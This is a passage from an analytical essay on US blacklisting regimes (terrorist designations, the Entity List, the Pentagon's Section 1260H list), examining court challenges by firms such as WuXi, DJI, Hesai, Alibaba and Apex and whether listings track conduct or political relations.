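2. It engages in terrorism, or keeps the capability and intent to do so.
3. Its terrorism threatens the security of US nationals or the national security of the United States.

The Secretary must tell congressional leaders seven days before publishing the listing, and the organisation then has 30 days to challenge it in the Washington appeals court.

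The court set the limits of its review in cases brought by the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group that the State Department listed in 1997. In its first ruling, in 1999, the court checked whether the Secretary had enough material to support the first two findings but refused to review the third. Following a 1948 Supreme Court decision, the judges reasoned that whether a foreign group threatens national security is a political judgment, which courts lack the information and responsibility to make. They also declined to decide whether the Secretary's material, some of it press reports and hearsay, was true. The Secretary therefore makes the one finding that separates groups that threaten Americans from groups that are violent only elsewhere without court review.

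The judges have been much stricter about procedure. In 2001 they held that once the Secretary tentatively decides to list a group, she must notify it, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it reply at least in writing, unless she shows a particular need to postpone these steps. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), an appeals court opinion that describes the 2001 ruling, applied the same rule to the Pentagon's list.

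A listed organisation can ask for removal after two years, and the Secretary of State must answer within 180 days. If five years pass without a request, the Secretary must review the listing anyway. The People's Mojahedin asked in 2008, arguing that it had given up violence in 2001 and handed its weapons to American forces in Iraq in 2003. The Secretary refused. In 2010 the court ruled that the group should have been shown the unclassified evidence before that decision. It sent the case back but left the listing in place. When the State Department had still not decided almost two years later, the judges gave it four months and warned that they would otherwise cancel the listing themselves. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton removed the group in September 2012.

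Only the organisation itself can challenge its listing. A person on trial for giving a listed group access to an AI model cannot argue in defence that the group should never have been on the list.

### The Entity List and the Apex case

To add a party to the Entity List, BIS needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a "significant risk" of doing so (section 744.11 of the export rules, in eCFR's *Part 744—Control Policy*). The section's examples include supporting terrorists, obstructing an American inspection of exported goods, and conduct that creates a risk of breaking the export rules.

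The facts must be specific, but they can concern what a company might do. BIS does not have to show them to the company before or after the listing.

The committee of departments that manages the list adds a name by majority vote, according to the Federal Register, but can remove one only by unanimous vote. If Commerce, State, Energy and the Treasury all wanted to remove a company, the Pentagon could block the removal by voting no, although the others could take the dispute to more senior officials. A listed company can send the committee a written request for removal but has no right to a hearing.

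On 23 November 2026 BIS used this standard to list seven companies, its first additions in more than a year. They include Megaspeed and Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS will apply a "presumption of denial" to applications to supply the seven companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*.

BIS gave the same reason for listing all seven companies, a significant risk that they were or could become involved in diverting advanced computing products. It described no violation by Apex, as China's state-run Global Times pointed out. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous because Apex has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions". That may well be true, but BIS cited a risk of diversion, and a company that has never diverted chips can still pose that risk.

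The facts behind the charge are harder to assess. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*, a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times, found it unclear which findings had led to the listing. Apex had clear financial ties to Megaspeed, a suspected smuggler. According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix had pledged IT equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations. BIS could reasonably see a risk in this, since Apex might have been able to claim the hardware if Speedmatrix had defaulted. But such deals are common among data centres and their customers, and no public evidence connects Apex itself to a diversion of chips.

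Another of the seven, the Malaysian company MSFusion, denies any equity links with Megaspeed, while The Straits Times describes it as a Megaspeed subsidiary. Company records should settle the question fairly easily, but BIS did not have to ask MSFusion about it before the listing.

It is reasonable to act on risk, because a smuggler can close one front company and open another in weeks. A listing is also milder than a conviction, though less so in practice, because suppliers can still apply for a licence but BIS expects to refuse. Ma Jihua, a Chinese industry analyst quoted by Global Times, objects that companies can now face restrictions "simply for being part of a particular supply chain or business network". The rule is slightly narrower than that, because BIS must have facts about the particular company, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

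Alibaba has promised to use "all legal avenues" against the Apex listing, but it has few. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually rely on when they ask a court to overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary. A company can still argue that BIS did something the statute plainly forbids. Esquel, a textile company, made this argument after BIS listed one of its Chinese units over forced labour, and lost in the Washington appeals court in 2022. Apex would probably find it even harder to win, because the rule expressly allows BIS to list a company because of a risk.

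A constitutional claim might fail too. In 2002 the same court held that a foreign organisation with no property or presence in the United States has no constitutional right to notice before a terrorism listing. A Singapore company that rents chips in Malaysia could be in the same position.

### Who counts as a Chinese military company

The Pentagon can put a company on the Section 1260H list if the company does commercial business, operates directly or indirectly in the United States, and meets either of two criteria. The first is that it is owned by, controlled by, "affiliated with" or acting for certain Chinese bodies. These include the army, the police and the Ministry of State Security, but also the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and SASAC, the commission that manages state-owned companies. The second is that it is a "military-civil fusion contributor", such as a company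 that knowingly receives Chinese government help through technology programmes begun by China's military-industrial planners, or one that the Chinese government has named a "Single Champion".

Affiliation means "close formal or informal association". The industry ministry regulates China's internet companies, so a large one could plausibly meet this definition even if it has never sold anything to the army.

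One judge read an earlier law as narrower. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, a phone maker, as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from buying its shares. The Pentagon cited Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder. In March, in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense*, Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read "affiliated with" in that law as requiring common ownership or control, and blocked the listing. The Pentagon agreed to drop the designation two months later. Contreras (2021) granted a similar injunction to a mapping company that May in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense*.

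Section 1260H replaced that law, and in December 2024 Congress added affiliation with the listed bodies as a ground for listing. Two Chinese companies then lost before a different judge in the same Washington trial court. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, lost in July 2025, and the drone maker DJI that September. The companies fared better in August 2026.

### WuXi AppTec, DJI and Hesai

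WuXi AppTec does research and manufacturing for drug companies, and about 70% of its 2025 revenue came from American customers. The Pentagon listed it in June 2026 and justified the listing in one sentence, stating that the company was indirectly owned by SASAC, China's state-asset regulator, and indirectly affiliated with the Chinese army and the agency that oversees defence technology. WuXi sued and obtained the internal report behind that sentence.

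The Pentagon claimed in its report that a state-owned aviation group held 5.32% of WuXi through an investment fund, but 5.32% was the share of the fund's money invested in WuXi. WuXi calculated that a real 5.32% stake would have been worth about $850 million, more than 40 times everything the fund owned, and that the fund's actual holding was worth about $200,000. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the Pentagon's claim "flat-out wrong".

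The evidence of affiliation was no better. The report cited drug studies that WuXi had supposedly conducted with military-linked universities and an army hospital, but the source listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. The same source listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at a hospital belonging to one of those universities. The judge observed that, by the report's logic, Michigan would also be a Chinese military company. On 7 August he barred the Pentagon from enforcing the listing while the case continues. By then WuXi had lost customers who were unlikely to return.

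A week later the appeals court partly reversed DJI's defeat. The Pentagon's published report on DJI had a section on how the company contributes to China's defence industry, but everything except the heading was blacked out. The trial judge had upheld the listing by relying on arguments from the Pentagon's lawyers and on other parts of the report. Garcia (2026) explains in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that courts may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency itself gave. The trial judge can now read the classified version and decide whether DJI or its lawyers may see any of it.

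DJI argued that it should have had notice before the listing, but only on the ground that the listing largely shut it out of its trade. The judges did not believe this of a company with 90% of the world's consumer drone market. Hesai's appeal, which the court decided four days later, relied on the list's automatic ban on certain government contracts, which also affects DJI but which DJI had not raised. In Hesai's case, the court ruled that such a ban, combined with damage to a company's reputation, triggers the constitutional right to due process. Applying the terrorism cases, it held that the Pentagon must notify a company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it.

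The Pentagon objected that a company with advance warning could sell assets or hide its owners. The court accepted that this risk could justify delaying notice in some cases, but thought it implausible for a publicly traded company that was already on the list. This reasoning leaves the Pentagon some room to list a small, previously unlisted private company without warning, because such a company could hide its ownership more easily.

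These companies won because the Pentagon made factual and procedural mistakes. The judges did not find that any of the three was free of military ties, and the Pentagon can try again with better evidence. Hesai and DJI are still on the list.

### What Alibaba won in October

The Pentagon listed Alibaba as a military-civil fusion contributor on 8 June 2026, on the grounds that it was "indirectly affiliated with" SASAC and affiliated with China's industry ministry, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*. Alibaba sued in California on 23 June, arguing that the listing lacked evidence and due process and that a related restriction on lobbying violated its freedom of speech.

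That restriction bars the Pentagon from doing business with any company whose lobbyists also work for a company on the 1260H list. Lobbying firms had to choose between Alibaba and American defence contractors, and the largest of them dropped Alibaba. In July the government agreed not to enforce the restriction against Alibaba until the judge, Eumi Lee, had considered the request for an injunction.

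On 26 October Lee granted the injunction. She found that Alibaba would probably succeed in its free-speech claim, and that it had been harmed by losing opportunities to put its views to Congress and the government, according to Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. She would not suspend the listing before examining the Pentagon's evidence. The ruling therefore lets Alibaba use its lobbyists again, but the company remains on the list and ineligible for Pentagon contracts. The restriction still applies to contractors who share lobbyists with other listed companies, according to The Legal 500's *Alibaba Wins Injunction Against DOW’s CMC Lobbying Ban* (2026). Two BYD subsidiaries have brought their own case against the restriction.

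The August rulings should help Alibaba with the rest of its case, though they do not bind a court in California. The WuXi judge doubted that the law covers "indirect" affiliation, which is how the Pentagon described Alibaba's tie to SASAC. The Pentagon's other ground, direct affiliation with the industry ministry, avoids that problem. To defeat that ground, Alibaba will probably have to show that the Pentagon misread the evidence, or that an ordinary relationship with a regulator is not a "close association". The second argument, if accepted, would affect many other companies on the list.

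### How the safeguards compare

None of the American lists gives a right to an in-person hearing. The table compares their other safeguards with those of the UN's ISIL and Al-Qaida list.

| List | Notice and evidence before listing | Regular review | Who can remove a name | Review in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State sponsors of terrorism | None | None required | President, after reporting to Congress | Practically none |
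| Foreign Terrorist Organizations | Notice and unclassified evidence, for groups with a US presence | On request after two years, otherwise after five | Secretary of State, or Congress by passing a law | Yes, except for the national-security finding |
| Entity List | None | At the committee's discretion | The committee, unanimously | Very limited |
| Section 1260H list | Notice and unclassified evidence, since August 2026 | Every year | Pentagon | Yes |
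| UN ISIL and Al-Qaida list | None | When nobody has reviewed a name for three years | The committee, normally by consensus | None at the UN |

The Pentagon's list has some of the mildest legal effects but now has some of the best safeguards, partly because a company must operate in the United States to be on it and so can usually claim constitutional rights there. By contrast, a company like Apex can be on the Entity List without ever having had an American office.

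European judges demand more. The UN, the European Union and the United States all sanctioned Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, for allegedly helping to finance al-Qaeda. The UN committee listed him in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets because the UN required it. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze on his assets because the EU had never told him the evidence against him. The European Commission then sent him a summary of the reasons and listed him again.

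In 2013 the court ruled for Kadi a second time. It held that EU judges must check that at least one of the stated reasons has a sufficiently solid factual basis, and that the authorities must prove it. If the authorities withhold secret evidence even from the judges, the judges must decide without it. The court found the allegations against Kadi unproven. An American judge had upheld the Treasury's listing of Kadi in 2012. European courts decide whether the evidence supports the allegation, while American courts decide only whether officials could reasonably have believed it.

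Under the European standard, a government whose evidence comes from an informant or an intercepted call may have to choose between exposing the source and losing the case, and allies may stop sharing such evidence. But the standard would have required BIS to substantiate at least one reason for listing Apex, which would have given Apex something to contest. WuXi shows that American courts can also identify a bad reason when they are allowed to read it.

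In December 2009, the UN responded to criticism of its own procedure by creating an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests for removal from the ISIL and Al-Qaida list. The Ombudsperson spends about four months collecting information from governments and two more discussing the case with the person concerned, then reports to the committee that manages the list. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, after an Ombudsperson review.

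The UN Ombudsperson process reverses the voting rule of the Entity List, where every department must agree to remove a company. If BIS had the same system and an independent reviewer recommended removing Apex, the company would stay listed only if every department voted to keep it. The Ombudsperson's office has weaknesses, since governments can withhold secret evidence from it and people on the UN's other sanctions lists cannot use it.

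DJI also complained of unequal treatment, which none of these procedures is designed to address. It argued that the Pentagon had listed it partly for being a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status that more than 1,600 companies hold, while leaving out Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan, which DJI believed had the same status and made products with military uses. The appeals court replied that the Pentagon had never considered those companies and did not have to search for every similar case before listing one. A company can therefore get a listing overturned if the Pentagon misread a document, but not merely because the Pentagon overlooked similar companies.

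## Do listings follow conduct or political relations?

DJI complained that the Pentagon listed it but left out similar companies. Critics make a broader version of this complaint about most of these lists. They say that governments treat the same conduct differently depending on who engages in it, and that a party's status changes when its relations with the listing government change, even if its conduct does not.

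To show unequal treatment, a critic has to compare parties that behaved alike. Showing political timing requires following one party over the years and checking what happened just before its status changed. Neither kind of evidence would show that a listed party is innocent, because a government can have political reasons for listing a real sponsor of terrorism.

Conduct and relations also tend to change together. A state that stops arming militants will usually get on better with Washington, so either could explain its removal from a list. Cases in which only one of them changed are more useful for telling which one listings follow.

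### The state-sponsor list since 1979

The State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism is a good test because it is old and has only ever included eight countries. Iran has been on it since 1984, and South Yemen came off in 1990 when it merged with North Yemen. The table covers the other six.

| Change | Conduct | Relations with Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq removed, 1982 | Support for terrorist groups continued | The US favoured Iraq in its war with Iran |
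| Iraq relisted, 1990 | Support had continued for years | Iraq invaded Kuwait |
| Iraq removed, 2004 | New government | The US had overthrown the old one |
| Libya removed, 2006 | Surrendered bombing suspects, paid compensation, gave up its weapons programmes | The two countries restored full relations |
| North Korea removed, 2008 | No known terrorist act since 1987 | Nuclear agreement |
| North Korea relisted, 2017 | Killing of Kim Jong-nam | Missile tests and the death of an American prisoner |
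| Cuba removed, 2015 | Little recent evidence of support | The two countries restored relations |
| Cuba relisted, 2021 | Sheltered Colombian rebel leaders and US fugitives | President Trump had reversed the thaw |
| Cuba's removal begun and cancelled, January 2025 | No known change | Change of US president |
| Sudan removed, 2020 | New government, compensation for victims | Sudan agreed to normal relations with Israel |
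| Syria removed, 2026 | New government fighting ISIS | The US had lifted most sanctions |

Iraq's removal from the list in 1982 is the critics' strongest example. The Reagan administration did not want Iraq to lose its war with Iran, and the removal made Iraq eligible for billions of dollars in agricultural credits and for sensitive technology. *Blacklisting as Foreign Policy* (Peed, 2005), a legal study of the list, quotes Noel Koch, who ran the Pentagon's counterterrorism programmes at the time. He said that "no one had any doubts" about Saddam Hussein's continued involvement with terrorism, and that the real reason for the removal was to help Iraq in the war. Later that year, Iraqi intelligence agents were implicated in an attempt to kill Israel's ambassador in London.

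Koch gave this account in 1990, when the United States was preparing to fight Iraq and its earlier policy had become an embarrassment. But later documents support him by showing that secretaries of state under Reagan and his successor knew Iraq was still harbouring terrorists. Peed goes too far in blaming the removal for Iraq's later weapons programmes, because Iraq had suppliers in many countries.

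North Korea stayed on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism for two decades, although the law requires only six months without support for terrorism before a country can be removed. It was added in 1988, after its agents bombed a South Korean airliner, and for years afterwards the State Department acknowledged in its own reports that it knew of no later act of terrorism by North Korea. It came off the list in October 2008, after it agreed to let inspectors verify its nuclear programmes. According to Peed, most observers thought Washington had kept it on the list as a bargaining chip for the nuclear talks.

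North Korea's relisting in 2017 followed its conduct more closely. That February, assassins used the nerve agent VX to kill Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia. North Korea also fired a missile over Japan that summer, and President Trump relisted the country in November. An earlier refusal is some evidence that the legal definition matters. In 2010 South Korea asked the United States to relist the North over the sinking of a South Korean warship. The Obama administration declined, even though South Korea was an ally, reasoning that an attack by one country's military on another's was not terrorism.

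The evidence from Cuba is mixed. Fidel Castro said in 1992 that Cuba had stopped supporting insurgents abroad, and the State Department found no evidence of direct financial or continuing material support for the FARC, then Colombia's largest rebel group, in its report for 2010. Michael Sheehan, President Clinton's counterterrorism coordinator, complained that groups in Congress kept Cuba on the list for other reasons. He told those who objected to Cuba's human rights record to "get your own sanctions, don't use mine". President Obama ordered a review of the listing in December 2014, when the United States and Cuba agreed to restore relations, and Cuba came off the list five months later.

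Secretary of State Mike Pompeo relisted Cuba in January 2021, eight days before the end of Trump's first term. He cited its support for Venezuela's president and its sheltering of American fugitives and Colombian rebel leaders. The dispute over the rebel leaders was new. They belonged to the ELN and had come to Havana for peace talks, and Cuba refused to extradite them after the group bombed a police academy in Bogotá in 2019. But some of the fugitives had already been in Cuba for decades when the United States took it off the list in 2015.

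The change of president in January 2025 provided the closest thing to an experiment. On January 14, President Biden notified Congress that he would remove Cuba from the list of state sponsors of terrorism, under a deal brokered by the Vatican in which Cuba would free 553 prisoners. A senior official said that a review had found no information to support the designation. Trump cancelled the removal on January 20, his first day back in office. Cuba's conduct is very unlikely to have changed in six days, so the reversal came from the change of president. Biden's approach was also questionable, because if the evidence did not support the listing, Cuba should not have had to release prisoners to get off it.

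Libya is the best example for defenders of the list. After years of American and UN sanctions, it handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. It later agreed to compensate the victims' families, and in 2003 it gave up its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes and admitted inspectors. Its conduct had clearly changed by the time it came off the list in 2006, though part of what it gave up was unrelated to terrorism.

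Sudan's conduct improved long before the United States took it off the list of state sponsors of terrorism. By 2005 the State Department had stopped classing Sudan as "not cooperating fully" against terrorism, a separate and milder designation, but still listed it as a sponsor. Peed points out that the department did not explain how a country could both cooperate against terrorism and sponsor it. Sudan came off the list in December 2020, after the army had overthrown its long-time ruler, Omar al-Bashir. The new government had paid $335 million for American victims of terrorist attacks and agreed to normal relations with Israel. The payment bears on terrorism, but relations with Israel are not part of the legal test.

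Syria's removal from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism in August 2026 fits both explanations. Secretary of State Marco Rubio credited the new government with joining the coalition against ISIS and with operations against al-Qaeda and Hezbollah, according to JNS's *US removes Syria from state terror sponsors list*. He also cited investment as a benefit, and the US envoy for Syria spoke almost entirely about investment. The United States had ended its main sanctions programme against Syria in July 2025, according to Anadolu's *What Syria's removal from US terrorism list means*, more than a year before it certified that Syria was no longer a sponsor of terrorism.

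Only when Iraq was removed in 1982 are American officials known to have believed that the country still supported terrorism. In the other cases, conduct had improved, sometimes many years earlier, and a diplomatic agreement or a change of government seems to have determined when the country was removed. Political relations have therefore distorted the list mainly by keeping countries on it after there was no longer evidence to justify listing them.

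### Countries that never went on it

Good relations can also keep a country from ever going on the list. Pakistan, the strongest example, supported the Taliban and guerrillas fighting in Kashmir. Peed, drawing on the former CIA official Paul Pillar, attributes Pakistan's absence from the list to American interests in South Asia. Greece, which critics also cite, is a weaker example because policing terrorism poorly is not the same as sponsoring it. In 2000 a commission created by Congress criticised both countries for failing to combat terrorism and suggested the milder "not cooperating fully" label for them.

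An undated analysis from The Washington Institute, a think tank, also cites the omission of Lebanon, whose governing coalition at the time included Hezbollah and whose government defended the group's activities. This omission is hard to explain by conduct, since the State Department kept Syria on the list partly because it supported Hezbollah.

But some American adversaries have also stayed off the list. Afghanistan under the Taliban sheltered al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001 but was never on it, perhaps because the United States did not recognise the Taliban as the country's government. In 2022 senators pressed the State Department to list Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. The Biden administration declined, arguing that a listing could obstruct food exports and aid to Ukraine.

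The Russian case suggests that listings depend on the penalties they carry as well as on friendship. Peed argues that Congress made the list more political by attaching more penalties to it, because each penalty gave the Secretary of State another reason not to name a useful country. A 1996 law, for example, let Americans sue listed states for torture and terrorism while other states kept their immunity. In 1993 the Supreme Court had barred an American from suing Saudi Arabia over alleged torture by its jailers, but in 2001 a Washington court let Americans sue Libya over imprisonment there. Libya's lawyers objected that a victim does not care whether the jailer is Saudi or Libyan. The judge upheld the distinction, but the objection is a good criticism of the list.

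### What predicts the listing of groups

The listing and later removal of the People's Mojahedin, the Iranian opposition group whose court cases set the rules for listing terrorist organisations, both raise doubts about whether such decisions follow conduct or political relations. When the State Department listed the group in 1997, an unnamed official told reporters that the decision was a goodwill gesture to Iran's newly elected president. When Hillary Clinton removed it in 2012, the department cited its renunciation of violence, more than ten years without a confirmed attack, and its cooperation in closing its camp in Iraq. By then, well-known former American officials had campaigned for the group, and a court had set a deadline for the decision. The group's conduct justified the removal, and some of the evidence was new, since it cooperated over the camp after the Secretary of State refused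 its earlier request in January 2009. But by the time of that refusal, it had already surrendered its weapons and gone about seven years without a confirmed attack.

Single cases like this are easy to cherry-pick, so several researchers have studied many groups at once. Colin Beck, a sociologist at Pomona College, and his student Emily Miner (2013) compared the American, British and EU lists with a dataset of terrorist attacks. They found no clear geopolitical interests behind the listings, but a group's level of activity did not explain them either, according to Pomona College Magazine's *Who Decides Who's a Terrorist?* (2015). Groups were more likely to be listed if they attacked aircraft, attacked allies of the United States or the EU, or had an Islamist ideology.

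Beck thinks that most groups that belong on the lists are there, and that attacks on aircraft, attacks on allies and ideology decide the marginal cases. Neither conduct nor political relations accounts for all three, because the first is conduct, the second involves both, and the third is neither. Officials may be looking for groups that resemble those behind the last major attack.

El Masri and Phillips (2021), in *Threat Perception, Policy Diffusion, and the Logic of Terrorist Group Designation*, widened the comparison to six authorities by adding India, Pakistan and Russia. Their data covered hundreds of militant groups from 1970 to 2016, including groups that no government had listed, which let them examine what set listed groups apart. Contrary to their expectations, governments were generally not more likely to list groups with more shocking targets and methods, such as those that attacked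 civilians. Even suicide attacks had no consistent association with listing.

Islamist motivation and a prior listing by another government were better predictors. Islamist motivation still mattered after controls for the groups' other characteristics. Most governments followed the United States. If the American list contains political choices, other governments may be copying them, and agreement among several governments is then weaker evidence of a group's conduct than it looks.

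*Seen Like a State* (Chou, 2016) covers only American listings and asks whether officials spare groups that look like legitimate contenders for power. According to a later summary by Beck and Schoon, Chou found that the more effective, representative and secular a group was, the less likely it was to be listed. These criteria, too, concern what a group is as well as what it does.

The lists still differ. ICCT, a counterterrorism research centre in The Hague, counts 81 groups on the American list, 84 on the British and 22 on the EU's. About half of the American entries, 70% of the British and a third of the European are Islamist. Some of the difference is legal, since only foreign groups can go on the American list. Allies can also disagree about a group they both know well. In 2016 Colombia's president asked Washington to delist the FARC, with which he was making peace, according to *The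 Determinants of Terrorist Listing*. Washington did so only in late 2021. The delay suggests that good relations alone don't decide listings, since Colombia was a close ally asking about its own rebels.

### The DeepSeek deferral

Research on the Entity List has mostly measured how a listing affects a company. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares listed Chinese companies with similar unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024 and estimates that a listing cut revenue by 58% and employment by 33%. It does not test why BIS chose those companies, but treats the choice as a problem for its method, because listed companies often work in strategic industries or had already attracted political attention. Nobody seems to have tested what predicts an Entity List listing, as Beck and Miner did for terrorist designations.

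The best evidence on AI companies is a single episode. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the interagency committee that manages the Entity List had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but that the Commerce Department had not published the listings (carried by The Straits Times as *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, 2026). Reuters' sources said that the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, and that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had avoided listing Chinese parties since late 2025 for that reason.

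Allegations like those against these companies normally lead to a listing. A senior State Department official said in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and tried to get American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Other companies on the unpublished list allegedly supplied parts for Russian drones that came down in Poland, and dozens allegedly sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. The committee's approval normally comes just before a listing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

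The deferral looks political when compared with the previous year's listings. In March 2025 BIS listed 80 parties, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which it accused of developing AI models and chips for military use. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* noted at the time that DeepSeek was not among them. The accusation against DeepSeek later that year was at least as serious. The two cases differ in other ways, though, since DeepSeek is famous and Beijing would probably have reacted more strongly to its listing.

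The timing of listings also fits the political explanation. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, calculate that BIS added names to the list every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. It added none from October 2025 until at least late June 2026, the longest gap since 2008. Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, that October. The Commerce Department then paused export-control actions affecting China, including the Affiliates Rule, which had extended restrictions to an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone.

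That suspension was an explicit trade. In return, China suspended its restrictions on exports of rare earths, which American defence, car and chip companies need, according to Crowell & Moring. Beijing treats its own lists the same way. It has suspended measures it imposed in April 2025 on 16 American companies on its export-control list and 11 on its Unreliable Entity List. Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry linked the latest extension, which runs for two months from 10 November 2026, to the results of trade talks with Washington. China did not cite the American companies' conduct as the reason for either decision.

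Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and BIS did not answer its questions about the gap. The truce also cannot fully explain the gap, because BIS stopped adding parties from every country, and listing a Turkish or Emirati trading company would not have broken a promise to Beijing. Reuters described a wider inability at BIS to issue rules, which may have caused some of the delay but does not explain why officials reportedly gave relations with China as the reason.

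### Why BIS listed Megaspeed when it did

BIS ended the gap on 23 November 2026 by listing Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies. Most of the grounds for suspecting Megaspeed were more than a year old by then. The new element was publicity, which followed reports earlier that month of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive and Alice Huang. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly on 13 November that the Commerce Department had not listed Megaspeed, ten days before it did so.

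Bloomberg had also provided new evidence that month by tracing Blackwell hardware to a Shanghai data centre. But Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said the department still had to explain "why this took so long", according to The Business Times. House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced the department's handling of the case. If it had, the delay came from a company's relations with its own government, which the usual argument about friendly and hostile countries leaves out.

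All seven companies are in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, so BIS could act without listing any company inside China, although Apex belongs to Alibaba. DeepSeek was still not on the Entity List, even though the NSA, CISA and FBI had accused it of industrial-scale distillation in September. SenseTime, another company that Anthropic accuses of distillation, has been on the list since 2019, but for its alleged role in the surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang.

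### The Pentagon and Anthropic

An American company can also be labeled a security risk in a political dispute. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about using frontier models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. RUSI recounts that the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and that the company sued. In June 2026, after meeting business leaders at the G7 summit, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's two newest models, which the department had justified by citing a national security threat, was then still in force.

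The dispute concerned Anthropic's conduct in that the company and its customer disagreed over the terms for using its models, but the label suggests sabotage or foreign infiltration. The Pentagon has a reasonable interest in suppliers that will not withdraw a tool during an operation. It could protect that interest by buying from a competitor, and RUSI notes that OpenAI and Google were seeking their own agreements with the US national security establishment.

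Trump's change of mind is harder to connect to anything Anthropic did. RUSI reports that the summit produced little beyond general remarks and news that the company and the White House were working on a way to assess the severity of flaws in AI models. Its author doubts that the truce will last and interprets the whole sequence as the government showing what it can do to an AI company. That interpretation may be too simple, because the Commerce Department had a specific report of a bypass in June, whatever its merits. The Pentagon's label and the Commerce order also came from different departments and rested on different facts.

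### The defence of discretion

Defenders of the lists can argue that the rules permit political judgments, since BIS may list a party for acting against the "foreign policy interests" of the United States. Officials openly cited those interests when they listed eight surveillance companies in Xinjiang in 2019 and companies that had helped China build military outposts in the South China Sea in 2020. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Government Adds Chinese Governmental and Commercial Organizations to the Entity List* describes the 2019 listings as an expansion of the list's earlier use. Albertson and colleagues note that Washington sometimes prefers the Entity List for China because broad sanctions could provoke too strong a response. On this view, a decision not to list DeepSeek while China is selling rare earths is an ordinary use of the same power.

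This defence is strong for the Entity List but weak for the state-sponsor list, where the legal test is whether a government has repeatedly supported terrorism. The Secretary of State decides, and courts will not review the decision, but nuclear inspections and relations with Israel are not part of the test. The Washington Institute calls an attempt to change a state's foreign policy "political in intent", but says cutting off support to a terrorist group is more like police work, for which the United States can expect help even from governments that dislike its policies. It warns that the list will look like a political tool if officials base it on general foreign policy rather than evidence about terrorism.

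A second defence is that a list gives leverage only if the government can bargain over it. If Libya could not have earned its way off the list, it would have had less reason to surrender the Pan Am suspects. The threat of listing can also work. In December 1992 the United States hinted that it might list Pakistan, and by January Pakistan had ordered Afghan fighters' groups to close their offices, ending a fifteen-year relationship with them.

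Sanctions have a mixed record as leverage, however. Peed cites a study by the Institute for International Economics, which found that sanctions contributed at least modestly to their goal in 34% of cases, but in only 24% of those begun between 1973 and 1990. When the goal was a major change of policy, sanctions without military force succeeded in only three of thirty cases. These figures cover all kinds of sanctions, and the effect of a terrorism listing is hard to separate from other events. Cuba's support for insurgents, for example, fell mostly because the Soviet Union collapsed.

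Bargaining also works badly if good conduct goes unrewarded. Sheehan wanted listed countries to see a clear way off the list, and North Korea and Sudan show why. A state that has stopped supporting terrorism but is still listed years later has little reason to expect anything from further cooperation. Gambill makes the complaint from a more hawkish position in *Playing Politics with Terrorist Designations Defeats Their Purpose*, arguing that inconsistency lets listed governments dismiss the label as unjust and encourages others to think they can get away with terrorism.

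Adding a company to the Entity List also warns no one until the listing is published. One of Reuters' sources said that listing the obscure companies mattered more than listing DeepSeek, since American suppliers may not know what those companies do. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, said that trade policy was "overshadowing" a critical national security tool. Washington may well have judged that the supply of rare earths mattered more, but officials have not publicly explained that judgment.

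The defence that a listing rests on secret evidence is the hardest to assess. Governments list some parties based on intelligence they cannot publish, and *Blacklisting Foreign Terrorist Organizations*, a legal study, examines cases in which the classified record is essential to the decision. Two groups that look alike in public reports may look quite different in classified ones. This could explain some of what Beck and Miner found, since their data came from public records of attacks, and why BIS listed Apex without describing a violation.

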